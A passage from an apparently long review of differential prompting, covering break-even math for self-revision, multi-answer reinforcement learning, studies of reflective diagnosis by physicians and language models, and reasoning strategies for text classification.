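The new prompt breaks even when r = h × a/(1 − a). *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) makes a similar split for models that revise their own answers. Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) applies the formula to any extra model call. The table shows how the break-even point changes.

| Starting accuracy | Rescue rate needed, as a multiple of the harm rate | Rescue rate needed if the harm rate is 5% | Change if the rescue rate is 30% and the harm rate 5% |
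|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5% | +12.5 points |
| 70% | 2.3 | 11.7% | +5.5 points |
| 76% | 3.2 | 15.8% | +3.4 points |
| 90% | 9.0 | 45% | −1.5 points |
| 95% | 19.0 | 95% | −3.3 points |

The prompt behaves the same way in every row, but its gain in the last column shrinks and then becomes a loss, because a model that starts out more accurate has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. This is a reason to expect less from a differential prompt on tasks that a model already does well.

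*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports how many errors models added and removed when they revised their answers without new information. This is related to differential prompting but does not test it. The first two rows below come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and the third comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Errors rescued | Correct answers harmed | Change |
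|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 85.8% | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected more wrong answers than OLMo, but its accuracy still fell. The smaller Llama model corrected the same share of its errors as the larger one and changed a much larger share of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started with so few correct answers.

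Rescue rates may also fall as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both less accurate, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. When a model starts at 94%, its rescue rate has to be nearly 16 times its harm rate to keep accuracy from falling, so DeepSeek would become less accurate if it spoiled more than about 1% of its correct answers.

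Savage and colleagues found a near-tie for GPT-4, but listing alternatives could still have corrected many errors and introduced about as many, so a team needs to count both. Some errors may seem corrected only because the answers are better formatted, as may have happened with Gemma under BiasPrompting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore separates changes in content from changes in format.

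#### How coverage limits rescues

A model can't choose the correct answer from a list that lacks it. One of Reitich's experiments can be used to track both the errors added and the errors removed on the same items. Llama 3.2 wrote four solutions to each of 200 grade-school math problems, and another model, Qwen 2.5, chose one. The first solution serves as the direct answer. With a differential prompt, one model would instead write and compare all the candidates in a single reply.

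The published rates imply that the first solution was right for 148 problems, or 74%, and that at least one of the four was right for 176, or 88%. Qwen chose a correct solution for 159 problems, so its selection accuracy was 159/176, or 90.3%, and its final accuracy was 79.5%. It replaced 13 wrong first solutions with correct ones (rescues) and two correct first solutions with wrong ones (harms).

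Reitich then shuffled the four solutions. Rescues rose to 18, but harms rose to 12, and the number of correct choices fell to 154. Qwen had picked Llama's first solution 79% of the time in the original order, but picked it only 28% of the time after the shuffle. Qwen's preference for whichever solution came first had protected correct answers but also blocked some rescues. Listing alternatives in codebook order, as the clinic template does, may remove a similar protection.

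Sometimes the alternatives add few correct answers. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and collected 594 groups of five answers. All five agreed in 520 groups. The first answer was right in 283 groups, and only 18 of the others contained a correct answer. A model that chose among the answers corrected five wrong first answers but replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy fell even though it started at only 48%, because the alternatives added too few correct answers to offset the loss of even 5% of the correct first answers.

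A differential prompt asks for distinct candidates, so it should prevent a list that repeats one answer five times, but all five candidates can still be wrong. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes bad luck, where a model could have produced the correct answer but didn't, from a blind spot, where it never would. More attempts help with bad luck, but neither more attempts nor more careful judging can remove a blind spot.

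### Which errors to expect

A confusion matrix shows which labels a model mixes up. Each row contains the items that share a correct label, and each column contains the items the model gave the same label. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. The matrix below uses invented numbers for 100 passages about missed clinic visits. Each cell gives the count with a direct answer, then the count with a differential prompt.

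| Correct code | Model chose transport | Model chose work conflict | Model chose distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport (60) | 56 → 50 | 3 → 8 | 1 → 2 |
| Work conflict (30) | 10 → 5 | 19 → 24 | 1 → 1 |
| Distrust (10) | 5 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 7 |

Accuracy rises only from 79 to 81%, but the errors change a great deal. The two lower rows gain eight correct answers and the top row loses six, so there are at least eight rescues and six harms. The table illustrates three shifts that a list of alternatives could plausibly cause. All three are conjecture because no published experiment seems to compare confusion matrices with and without a written list of candidates.

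**Fewer first-impression errors.** With a direct answer, the invented model uses "transport" as a default and assigns it to 15 passages that belong elsewhere. The list reduces these errors to seven. Researchers have measured how often models keep their first answers when nobody asks for alternatives. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 math solutions from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the models' checks after a first answer left it unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reasoning after the first answer added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Requiring a list of alternatives might make first answers less persistent.

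Listing alternatives can make a model use rare codes more often, because the list gives a rare code as much space as a common one and the arguments usually don't mention how often each code occurs. The model may then correctly label passages that it would otherwise have given the common code, but it may also apply the rare code to many passages where it doesn't belong. Suppose "distrust" applies to two of 100 passages. If the model finds both but also assigns "distrust" to three of the other 98, three of its five "distrust" labels are wrong. A team can see these errors by checking the rare code's column in the confusion matrix as well as its row.

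A list of alternatives can increase confusion between close categories. Once the model has written a good case for both "transport" and "work conflict", it may move some clear transport passages to "work conflict". In the invented table, these errors rise from three to eight. The risk is probably highest where the coders followed a rule that the prompt doesn't contain. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) found that unstated labeling rules were the most common cause of errors by Jev, a decision model that saw only the names of the labels. They affected 18 test sets from 12 of 17 papers. For example, Jev took "Incitement to Violence" literally and assigned it to 85 posts, whereas the human labelers assigned it to 150. A model can't recover a rule like that by arguing from the ordinary meaning of the label.

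### Training models to give several answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues trained models to write lists of answers and compared them with models trained to give one answer. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The machine learning conference ICML also lists the paper as *Escaping the Mode*.

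Their list prompt is close to a differential prompt, except that it never asks the model to choose one answer at the end. It tells the model to propose several answers, think separately about why each could be correct or incorrect, and output exactly K distinct answers. The researchers treat the first answer as the model's choice because they found that the model usually lists its most likely answer first.

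#### The two rewards

Ordinary training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The set-level reward adds these up over the list:

R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*]

Here aᵢ is the i-th answer on the list, Y* is the set of correct answers, and the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is in that set and 0 if it isn't. When there is only one correct answer, the reward is 1 if that answer appears anywhere on the list. The order makes no difference, so the reward alone doesn't train the model to put its best answer first.

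A list with duplicates gets no reward, but near-duplicates can still pass. In one of the paper's programming examples, two of the three supposedly distinct solutions do the same thing with different variable names. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues later used the method as a baseline in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026). They found that the variety of its answers, measured by which parts of a task each one did well, stopped growing early in training.

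The calibrated version also asks for a confidence, qᵢ, between 0 and 1 for each answer and subtracts a penalty:

R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*] − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*])²

If a model lists tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.4, pneumonia with 0.3 and bronchitis with 0.3, and only the first two count as correct, the list scores 2 for correctness. The penalty is (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.31, so the total is 1.69. The model can reduce the penalty by making each confidence match the chance that the answer is correct.

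#### What happened to the answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three kinds of task and asked it to list three answers to each problem. In DDXPlus, the model proposes diagnoses from descriptions of patients. HotPotQA-Modified contains trivia questions with some of the necessary background text removed. MBPP contains short programming tasks, and any program that passes the tests is correct. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

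| Reward | Trained to give | Prompted for | DDXPlus | HotPotQA-Modified | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | one answer | one answer | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Correctness | one answer | three answers | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Correctness | three answers | three answers | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Calibrated | one answer | one answer | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Calibrated | one answer | three answers | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
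| Calibrated | three answers | three answers | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

On DDXPlus, models trained to give one answer did worse when the prompt asked for three. Training for lists raised the paper's score for correct answers per set from 0.62 to 0.79 with the correctness reward and from 0.65 to 0.77 with the calibrated reward, but it didn't restore the accuracy of the first answer.

On the project page for *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, the researchers write that prompting single-answer models for several answers "doesn't work". But in the programming results, the list prompt alone raised top-1 accuracy from 0.29 to 0.35 in one comparison and from 0.27 to 0.35 in another. Training models to produce lists raised it much further, though part of that gain may come from better training and not from comparing alternatives. Taveekitworachai and colleagues, who also trained models on lists, suggest that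 several attempts per response give a model more to learn from.

HotPotQA-Modified is the best dataset for applying the coverage formula because each question has one correct answer. After list training with the correctness reward, the list contained the correct answer for 27% of questions and the first answer was right for 19%, so selection accuracy was about 70%. The model trained and prompted for one answer also scored 19%, so listing alternatives did not make the first answer more accurate.

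#### Why the DDXPlus comparison is imperfect

Several diagnoses count as correct for each DDXPlus patient. In one case, a 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The answer key lists nine diagnoses, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, bronchitis and acid reflux. A model trained to give lists answered pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Its first answer was wrong, but the other two were right. A model trained to give one answer chose tuberculosis, with 95% confidence, and was right. Top-1 accuracy here measures whether one answer matches any diagnosis on the key, while a physician or a coder usually has to find the single best label.

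The list prompt also uses a format that is unfamiliar to a model trained only on single answers, which could explain some of that model's losses. The models trained on lists were trained on the format, but they were never rewarded for choosing the best answer from a list. None of the models was trained to list candidates, compare them and then commit to one, so the drop from 0.50 to 0.42 is a reason for caution about differential prompts but does not directly measure their effect.

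Puri and colleagues define "coverage", their score for correct answers per set, as the share of the K answers that are correct. But the programming scores reach 1.38, and a share can't exceed 1, so those figures must be average counts. A separate table for DDXPlus seems to contain shares, because its scores fall from 0.78 with two answers to 0.62 with five, while they report that the number of correct answers rises. The direction of the DDXPlus improvement is therefore more reliable than its size.

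#### What happened to confidence

The calibrated reward brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy on DDXPlus. The researchers measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the first answer, the error was 0.34 after ordinary single-answer training and 0.16 after list training. With the calibrated reward, it fell to 0.02 for single answers and 0.01 for lists.

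On HotPotQA-Modified, the calibrated list model had a gap of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the calibrated single-answer model. The list model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be correct, but the list contained the correct answer less than 30% of the time.

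## Medical diagnosis: experiments with physicians and with models

Researchers had physicians use structured reflection on alternative diagnoses about fifteen years before anyone put the method into prompts for language models. The method helped physicians most on complex cases. Medical students often listed the right disease but then chose another, and some language models have since done the same.

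### Deliberate reflection, step by step

Here are Kuhn and colleagues' steps of deliberate reflection, applied to the man with chest pain in Savage and colleagues' example. Suppose his physician first thinks of a new heart attack.

1. The physician writes down the first diagnosis, a new heart attack.
2. The findings for it are the severe chest pain and the heart attack two months ago.
3. The findings against it are the normal troponin and the scratching sound over the heart.
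4. A finding that the physician would expect, but that is absent, is an electrocardiogram with changes in one region of the heart. This patient's changes are widespread.
5. The physician names an alternative, Dressler syndrome, and repeats steps 2 to 4 for it. A third diagnosis, such as a clot in the lung, gets the same treatment.
6. The physician ranks the three diagnoses and puts Dressler syndrome first.

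Step 4 is easy to skip because a case description rarely mentions what is missing. The physician has to remember what the disease normally looks like and compare that with the case. The clinic template includes a similar step, in which the model names the part of a definition that the passage does not meet.

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, tested reflection on 42 residents (physicians in specialist training) in Brazil. Each resident diagnosed 16 cases, using pattern recognition for some and reflection for others. Reflection made no significant difference overall. It improved accuracy on complex cases and left it unchanged on simple ones, though this contrast was only just statistically significant (F = 4.48, p ≈ 0.04).

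Reflection can also counter availability bias, the tendency to overrate a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents evaluated the diagnoses of six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones, according to HealthDay's summary. Second-year residents made errors that fit the bias. When the residents then reflected on the cases, accuracy improved among both first-year and second-year residents.

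The evidence from students is weaker. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 61 final-year students 12 images of skin conditions and gave them 30 seconds for a first diagnosis. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the features for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other group worked on a word puzzle. Final accuracy was 49.7% with reflection and 38.4% without.

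About half of that gap existed before anyone reflected, because the reflection group's first diagnoses were already more accurate (46.0% versus 40.5%). Reflection added 3.8 points, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two students, while the puzzle group lost 2.1 points. The researchers assigned whole teaching groups to each condition instead of individual students, so the students in the two conditions may have differed from the start.

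The gap was larger on the six easier images (76.8% against 60.1%) than on the six harder ones (22.7% against 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance). This seems to contradict the evidence that reflection helps on complex cases. But a case may be hard because its clinical findings conflict, which reflection can help to sort out, or because the student never learned to recognize the disease.

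Extra time may explain some of the benefit. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that residents may have improved because they had longer to assess the case, not because reflection reduced their bias. In the skin experiment, the puzzle took as long as the reflection, but students who did the puzzle didn't get to look at the image again. The same ambiguity applies to language models, since a differential prompt also makes a model write more before it answers.

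### Lists that students write and lists that they receive

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four written cases, including appendicitis and colon cancer. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other students were asked to fill in a table with the evidence for and against their first diagnosis and either two or six alternatives.

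Neither version improved the final diagnosis. The control group was right in 47% of cases and the reflecting groups in 42% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the correct diagnosis appeared in the reflecting students' tables in 70% and 72% of cases. Asking for six alternatives added almost nothing, partly because students with room for six wrote only three on average. Of the diagnoses that changed between right and wrong, 30 became right and 40 became wrong.

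Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may already reason slowly and analytically, so even their first impressions involve some reflection. They also note that the cases were difficult but not complex, since no patient had a second disease.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues separated the effect of writing a list of diagnoses from the effect of receiving one. They randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients with shortness of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests on a computer. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. Another group wrote down every diagnosis it considered and ranked them. The remaining students did the same and also received a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses. The checklist contained the correct diagnosis for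 half of their cases, and the students knew that it might be incomplete.

The table combines the two experiments. Its last column is the share of correct final diagnoses divided by the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis. This ratio equals selection accuracy if every correct final diagnosis was on the student's own list.

| Experiment | Instruction | Correct diagnosis on the student's list | Final diagnosis correct | Selection accuracy |
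|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambe and colleagues | First impression only | – | 47% | – |
| Lambe and colleagues | Two alternatives | 70% | 42% | 60% |
| Lambe and colleagues | Six alternatives | 72% | 41% | 57% |
| Kämmer and colleagues | Final diagnosis only | – | 49% | – |
| Kämmer and colleagues | Own list | 69% | 53% | 77% |
| Kämmer and colleagues | Own list, with a checklist that held the correct diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 84% |
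| Kämmer and colleagues | Own list, with a checklist that lacked it | 66% | 43% | 65% |

Only the checklist that included the correct diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. The gain from 49% to 53% among students who wrote their own lists and the drop to 43% with the incomplete checklist could each be due to chance. Students given the incomplete checklist often thought of the correct diagnosis themselves but seem to have chosen it less often than students who had no checklist. An incomplete list may make a diagnosis that isn't on it look less likely.

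Students given the incomplete checklist also took longer per case, at 4 minutes 20 seconds compared with 2 minutes 59 seconds in the control group. They rated their confidence higher, at 68 out of 100 on average compared with 59, although they were right slightly less often.

These results don't transfer directly to coding interviews with a codebook. The checklist gave students possibilities that the control group had to think of unaided, whereas a model that codes interviews sees all the codes even when it answers directly. A differential prompt only makes the model write out and compare alternatives, so it is more like the instruction to write one's own list. The incomplete checklist is more like a program that shortlists labels before the model sees them, and its results suggest that such a program can do harm when it drops the right label.

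### The first prompts for language models

In *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning*, Wu, Chen and Chen (2023) had InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, play a doctor who questions a patient and then picks a diagnosis from a supplied list. Before asking each new question, the model summarized the findings so far, wrote a ranked differential and chose a question to narrow it down. The prompt included two sample conversations in this format. Accuracy improved by 15% compared with a prompt that had the model ask its questions without any written reasoning.

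This comparison can't show that the list of alternatives caused the gain, because any written reasoning might have helped. The differential also guided the next question in these conversations, so a better list could bring in new evidence. A model that labels a finished interview can't gain evidence this way, because it can't ask the patient anything.

Savage and colleagues more usefully compared a differential prompt with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They took diagnostic questions from the United States medical licensing exam and removed the answer options, so the models had to name the disease themselves. In the plain prompt, they asked for "a step-by-step deduction that identifies the correct response". In the differential prompt, they told the model to "use step by step deduction to create a differential diagnosis" and then to find the correct response in the same way.

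Each prompt also contained two solved cases. One was the man with chest pain. The other was an 80-year-old woman who suddenly struggled to breathe after hip surgery. The differential solution to her case lists six possible causes, including a clot in the lung, blood loss and a fat embolism, in which fat enters the bloodstream. It ends with fat embolism as the diagnosis because the small red spots on her chest make it more likely, but includes no reason to reject the other five.

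The researchers tested three more styles of reasoning: matching findings to diseases (intuitive), working through the underlying physiology (analytic), and updating a probability with each finding (Bayesian). GPT-3.5 answered 518 exam questions and GPT-4 answered 498. GPT-4 also diagnosed 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, exam questions | GPT-4, exam questions | GPT-4, journal cases |
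|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 46% | 76% | 38% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% | 34% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% | – |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% | – |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% | – |

The differential prompt clearly lowered GPT-3.5's score, with a 95% confidence interval for the loss of 3.4 to 14 points. Neither result for GPT-4 was statistically significant. Its interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 6.7 on the exam questions, and from a loss of 11.4 to a gain of 2.1 on the hard journal cases. The true effect on GPT-4 could therefore be a modest gain on the exam and a substantial loss on the journal cases, or no change on either.

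GPT-3.5 was right only 31% of the time when it answered directly, without reasoning or solved examples. The differential prompt scored about 7 points higher than that, but about 9 points lower than plain reasoning. Wu and colleagues compared their prompt with one that had no written reasoning, and this much lower baseline may explain the large gain they found.

Savage and colleagues expected the diagnostic prompts to beat plain reasoning, and they offer three explanations for why GPT-4 didn't benefit. It may reason so differently from physicians that their strategies don't help it. It may reach its diagnosis another way and then write it up in the requested format. Or it may already have reached the highest accuracy the case descriptions allow. The last explanation is more plausible for the exam questions than for the journal cases, where GPT-4 was wrong more than 60% of the time and the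 list still didn't help.

Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked for a list but not for objections, so it left out steps 3 and 4 of deliberate reflection. In the debate experiments by Fang and colleagues, removing the critic also lowered accuracy. The result by Savage and colleagues is good evidence against simply adding a list to a prompt for an older model, but they did not test the full differential prompt.

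### Checking each diagnosis backward

*Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Dual-Inf, a system that adds something like those missing steps. It reasons from symptoms to diagnoses and then back to symptoms.

One call to a model reads the patient's notes and proposes diagnoses with reasons. A second call lists the typical symptoms of each diagnosis. A third compares those symptoms with the notes, looks for gaps and filters out diagnoses that seem doubtful. These go back to the first step as feedback, and the cycle can run up to five times. For the man with chest pain, the first call might propose a new heart attack. The second would list raised troponin among its usual signs, and the third would find normal troponin in the notes and mark the diagnosis as doubtful.

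The researchers tested Dual-Inf on patient notes for which physicians had written their own differentials, averaging 4.6 diagnoses per patient. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 0.533 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 0.472 for self-consistency and 0.440 for plain chain-of-thought. Dual-Inf's reasons also matched the physicians' reasons more often, scoring 0.446 compared with 0.334 for self-consistency.

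All of these figures measure how well one list of diagnoses matches another. The physicians did not rank their diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether Dual-Inf would choose a better single answer. The gain in accuracy is evidence that backward checking produces better candidates, though the checking requires several extra calls to the model.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the backward step relies on the model's medical knowledge. If the model wrongly lists a symptom as typical of a disease, the symptom's absence from the notes will count against that diagnosis, even if it is correct. A codebook reduces this danger because the prompt defines each code, so the model only has to check the passage against that definition. Backward checking may therefore suit text coding better than medicine, but this is a guess.

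### Good diagnoses and poor differentials

By 2026, several studies had found that models name the right disease more reliably than they list the alternatives. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. As each case unfolds, the model first identifies the conditions that belong in the differential, then chooses tests, and later names the final diagnosis and the treatment.

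The researchers counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Failure rates on the differential questions often exceeded 80%, and HealthDay (2026) reports that every model's rate did. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas physicians keep several possibilities open.

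The scoring rule exaggerates the contrast, because a question with one correct answer is much easier to get completely right than one that requires a decision about every option. If a model decides correctly about each of ten options 85% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). In the paper's regression, which seems to use a more lenient measure of accuracy, differential questions still scored about 21 points below final diagnoses.

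*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) used 36 cases from the same manual and a much more generous scoring rule. The score was the share of correct conditions that the model selected. As the paper describes it, the rule did not penalize wrong selections, so a model that selected every option would score 100%. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, scored 71.0% on the differential questions.

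We also can't tell from the failure rates whether models settled on one answer too early. A model fails if it leaves out a plausible disease or adds an implausible one, and the published rates combine the two. The stages differ in difficulty too, because the model answers the differential question before it sees the later test results and gives the final diagnosis after seeing them.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, which tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases, found the same order. The models requested information over three rounds, and another language model graded their diagnosis, treatment plan and reasoning about alternatives. The researchers checked the grader's accuracy against one experienced hematologist. Mean scores were 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for differential reasoning. Differential reasoning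 was the weakest component for every model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score.

The reasoning that the models produced before answering scored higher, though on a separate rubric. For the 17 models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, it earned 89.0% of the available points for differential diagnosis and 77.5% for considering alternatives. The two rubrics may differ in strictness, or the models may have considered alternatives in their reasoning and then left them out of their answers. In the second case, an instruction to list alternatives could improve the visible differential without changing how the model reaches its diagnosis.

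#### Good lists with the wrong diagnosis on top

Other studies found the opposite weakness, in which a model lists the correct diagnosis but often doesn't rank it first. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google model for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult journal cases. Its list of up to ten diagnoses included the correct one in 59.1% of cases and ranked it first in 29.2%, or about half of the cases where it was listed.

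Physicians who used AMIE showed a similar pattern. The model helped them more with their lists than with their first choices. Their lists contained the correct diagnosis in 51.8% of cases, compared with 44.5% for physicians who used search engines and other standard resources. Their first choices were correct in 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.3% for the other group.

In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, a model with a chain-of-thought prompt listed the correct diagnosis among its top three 82% of the time and ranked it first 55% of the time, compared with 76% and 61% for human experts. The study found no overall difference in accuracy between the methods. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which concerns hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, also reports that GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis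 in the differential but not rank it first. In the same study, DeepSeek's differentials scored close to perfect, while physicians were better at the main diagnosis.

These findings are compatible because the studies used different standards for a good list. McDuff and colleagues counted a list as correct if it contained the disease the patient turned out to have. Rao and colleagues required every condition a physician should consider at that point. A list can easily meet the first standard but not the second. For example, if a man with chest pain has Dressler syndrome and the model lists only that and a heart attack, the list contains the right answer but omits a tear in the aorta, which could kill him within hours if he had it.

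Newer scoring schemes are designed to capture this difference. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), a four-item differential can count as complete if it omits unlikely or non-urgent conditions, but not if it omits a diagnosis that would be dangerous to miss. The top score in *AI Consilium* (2026) requires arguments for and against each important alternative and a way to confirm or exclude it. These requirements are close to those in a full differential prompt, and they would let researchers grade the arguments as well as the diagnoses listed.

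### Being right without a good list

A complete differential isn't always necessary for a correct diagnosis. Once a test result points to one disease, a model can recognize it without weighing the others. This probably explains the high scores for final diagnosis in the *MSD Manual* cases, because those questions come after the tests. Physicians need the list earlier, to decide what to test for and which dangerous conditions to exclude.

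Differential prompts therefore have little room to improve final diagnoses of this kind. Chai and Zomorrodi left the final diagnosis out of their prompt comparison because all three of their models had scored at least 96.8% on it.

The researchers also tested MedPrompt on the earlier questions. This method adds written reasoning and three solved cases, shuffles the answer options over several runs and combines the answers. It resembles the differential prompt but doesn't tell the model to argue against each candidate. On differential questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.6% to 59.2% or 56.9%, depending on which of two ways the researchers used to choose the solved cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 62.3% to 47.6% with solved cases similar to the question, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed between 69.0% and 72.3%. The same method raised Gemini's score for choosing diagnostic tests from 46.5% to 71.5%.

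The losses on differential questions may partly come from the scoring. A model that reasons about each condition will probably exclude more of them, and under this rule it loses credit for every correct condition it drops but gains none for excluding a wrong one. The test covered only about 25 cases, but it does show that written reasoning and examples can help the same model with one clinical decision and hurt it on another.

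AMIE's results on the journal cases leave far more room for improvement. In about 30% of cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list but not in first place. Better comparison of the candidates could in principle correct many of these, and listing evidence against each one is a natural way to try. But the students in the experiment by Lambe and colleagues wrote down evidence for and against each diagnosis and did no better than the control group, even though they had the correct diagnosis on the list 70% of the time.

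A differential could also help by showing which information is missing. In the blood-cancer cases, models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). In the last round, the models obtained only about 26% of what was available. Asking which test would distinguish the top two diagnoses might have led them to request more. In text coding, the closest equivalent is to flag a passage for a person who can check the recording or the rest of the interview.

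### Reasoning models

Rao and colleagues found that models built for reasoning scored higher than others on the study's combined measure (0.76 against 0.67) but still had trouble with differentials. The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the reasoning models were also newer on the whole and the researchers had left optional reasoning settings off. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, the best reasoning models diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly. Most reasoning models did slightly better than their general-purpose counterparts, but the differences could be due to chance.

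Neither study compared a differential prompt with a plain one. That comparison seems to be missing for reasoning models in medicine. It would test the same model on the same cases twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to argue for and against each candidate diagnosis before choosing one. Savage and colleagues came closest, but they tested two models that did not reason unless the prompt told them to.

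Some developers now build the instruction to list alternatives into training. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a training prompt that tells the model to infer possible diagnoses and related tests, refine the list in several rounds and check for missed possibilities. The model ends with a ranked list of at most ten. A model trained this way would probably list alternatives without being asked, so a differential prompt might add only the objections and the final choice.

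## Sorting text into categories and coding it with a codebook

A patient has a disease whether or not a physician names it, and a later test can often confirm which one, but nothing comparable settles which category a text belongs to. AG News, a widely used collection of news articles, has the categories World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Sci/Tech includes an article about an Indian state's new wireless broadband, and World includes one about an American broadcaster that gave Republican committees free airtime. A model could produce good arguments for labeling the first article World and the second Business.

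Text classification is easier than diagnosis in one respect, because the prompt normally contains every label. But the boundaries between labels are conventions. Researchers score the model against a reference label that is often just what a few human coders agreed on, so a sensible answer can count as wrong.

### Seven ways to reason about a short text

Guo and colleagues built TextReasoningBench, published in March 2026, to find out whether reasoning improves text classification. They tested nine models on five datasets. One is AG News, and another sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. The other three have two labels each and cover positive and negative film reviews, ironic tweets and sarcastic tweets. The researchers ran every test five times. They compared direct answers, chain-of-thought (prompted with "Let's think step by step"), self-consistency,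 tree-of-thoughts and three other strategies:

- Bagging of cues collects separate observations about the text, each with a tentative label, and combines them.
- Graph-of-thoughts extends tree-of-thoughts by letting the model merge branches of reasoning and return to earlier ones.
- Long chain-of-thought gives the model up to 2,048 tokens, four times the usual limit, and room to check its own work. Among the small models, only Qwen3-8B used it.

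The shared prompt contained the names of the labels but no definitions, so the models had no rule for cases like the broadband article.

Plain chain-of-thought was more accurate than a direct answer in 24 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, about what would be expected by chance. It improved most models' accuracy on news topics and sarcasm but lowered most models' accuracy on question types. For example, one model correctly labeled "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as a question about people when it answered directly, but labeled it "description" after reasoning. The second label is defensible because the question asks for a description of Lincoln.

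*Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) found just as little benefit with GPT-4. The model judged whether tweets and congressional newsletters supported Donald Trump. Having it reason before choosing a label lowered its accuracy from 89% to 87% and tripled the cost.

#### Tree-of-thoughts and the differential prompt

Tree-of-thoughts is the closest of the seven strategies to a differential prompt, because the model develops several branches of reasoning and takes its label from the one it rates highest. Guo and colleagues describe the method only in general terms and do not print their prompt. In their description, a branch is a partial line of reasoning and need not stand for a different label, so all the branches could lead to "World". The model also doesn't have to write down the evidence against each label. The results are therefore indirect evidence about differential prompts.

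*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) uses the same name for a method in which the model lists no alternatives. The model writes one step of reasoning, rates it and tries again if the rating is too low.

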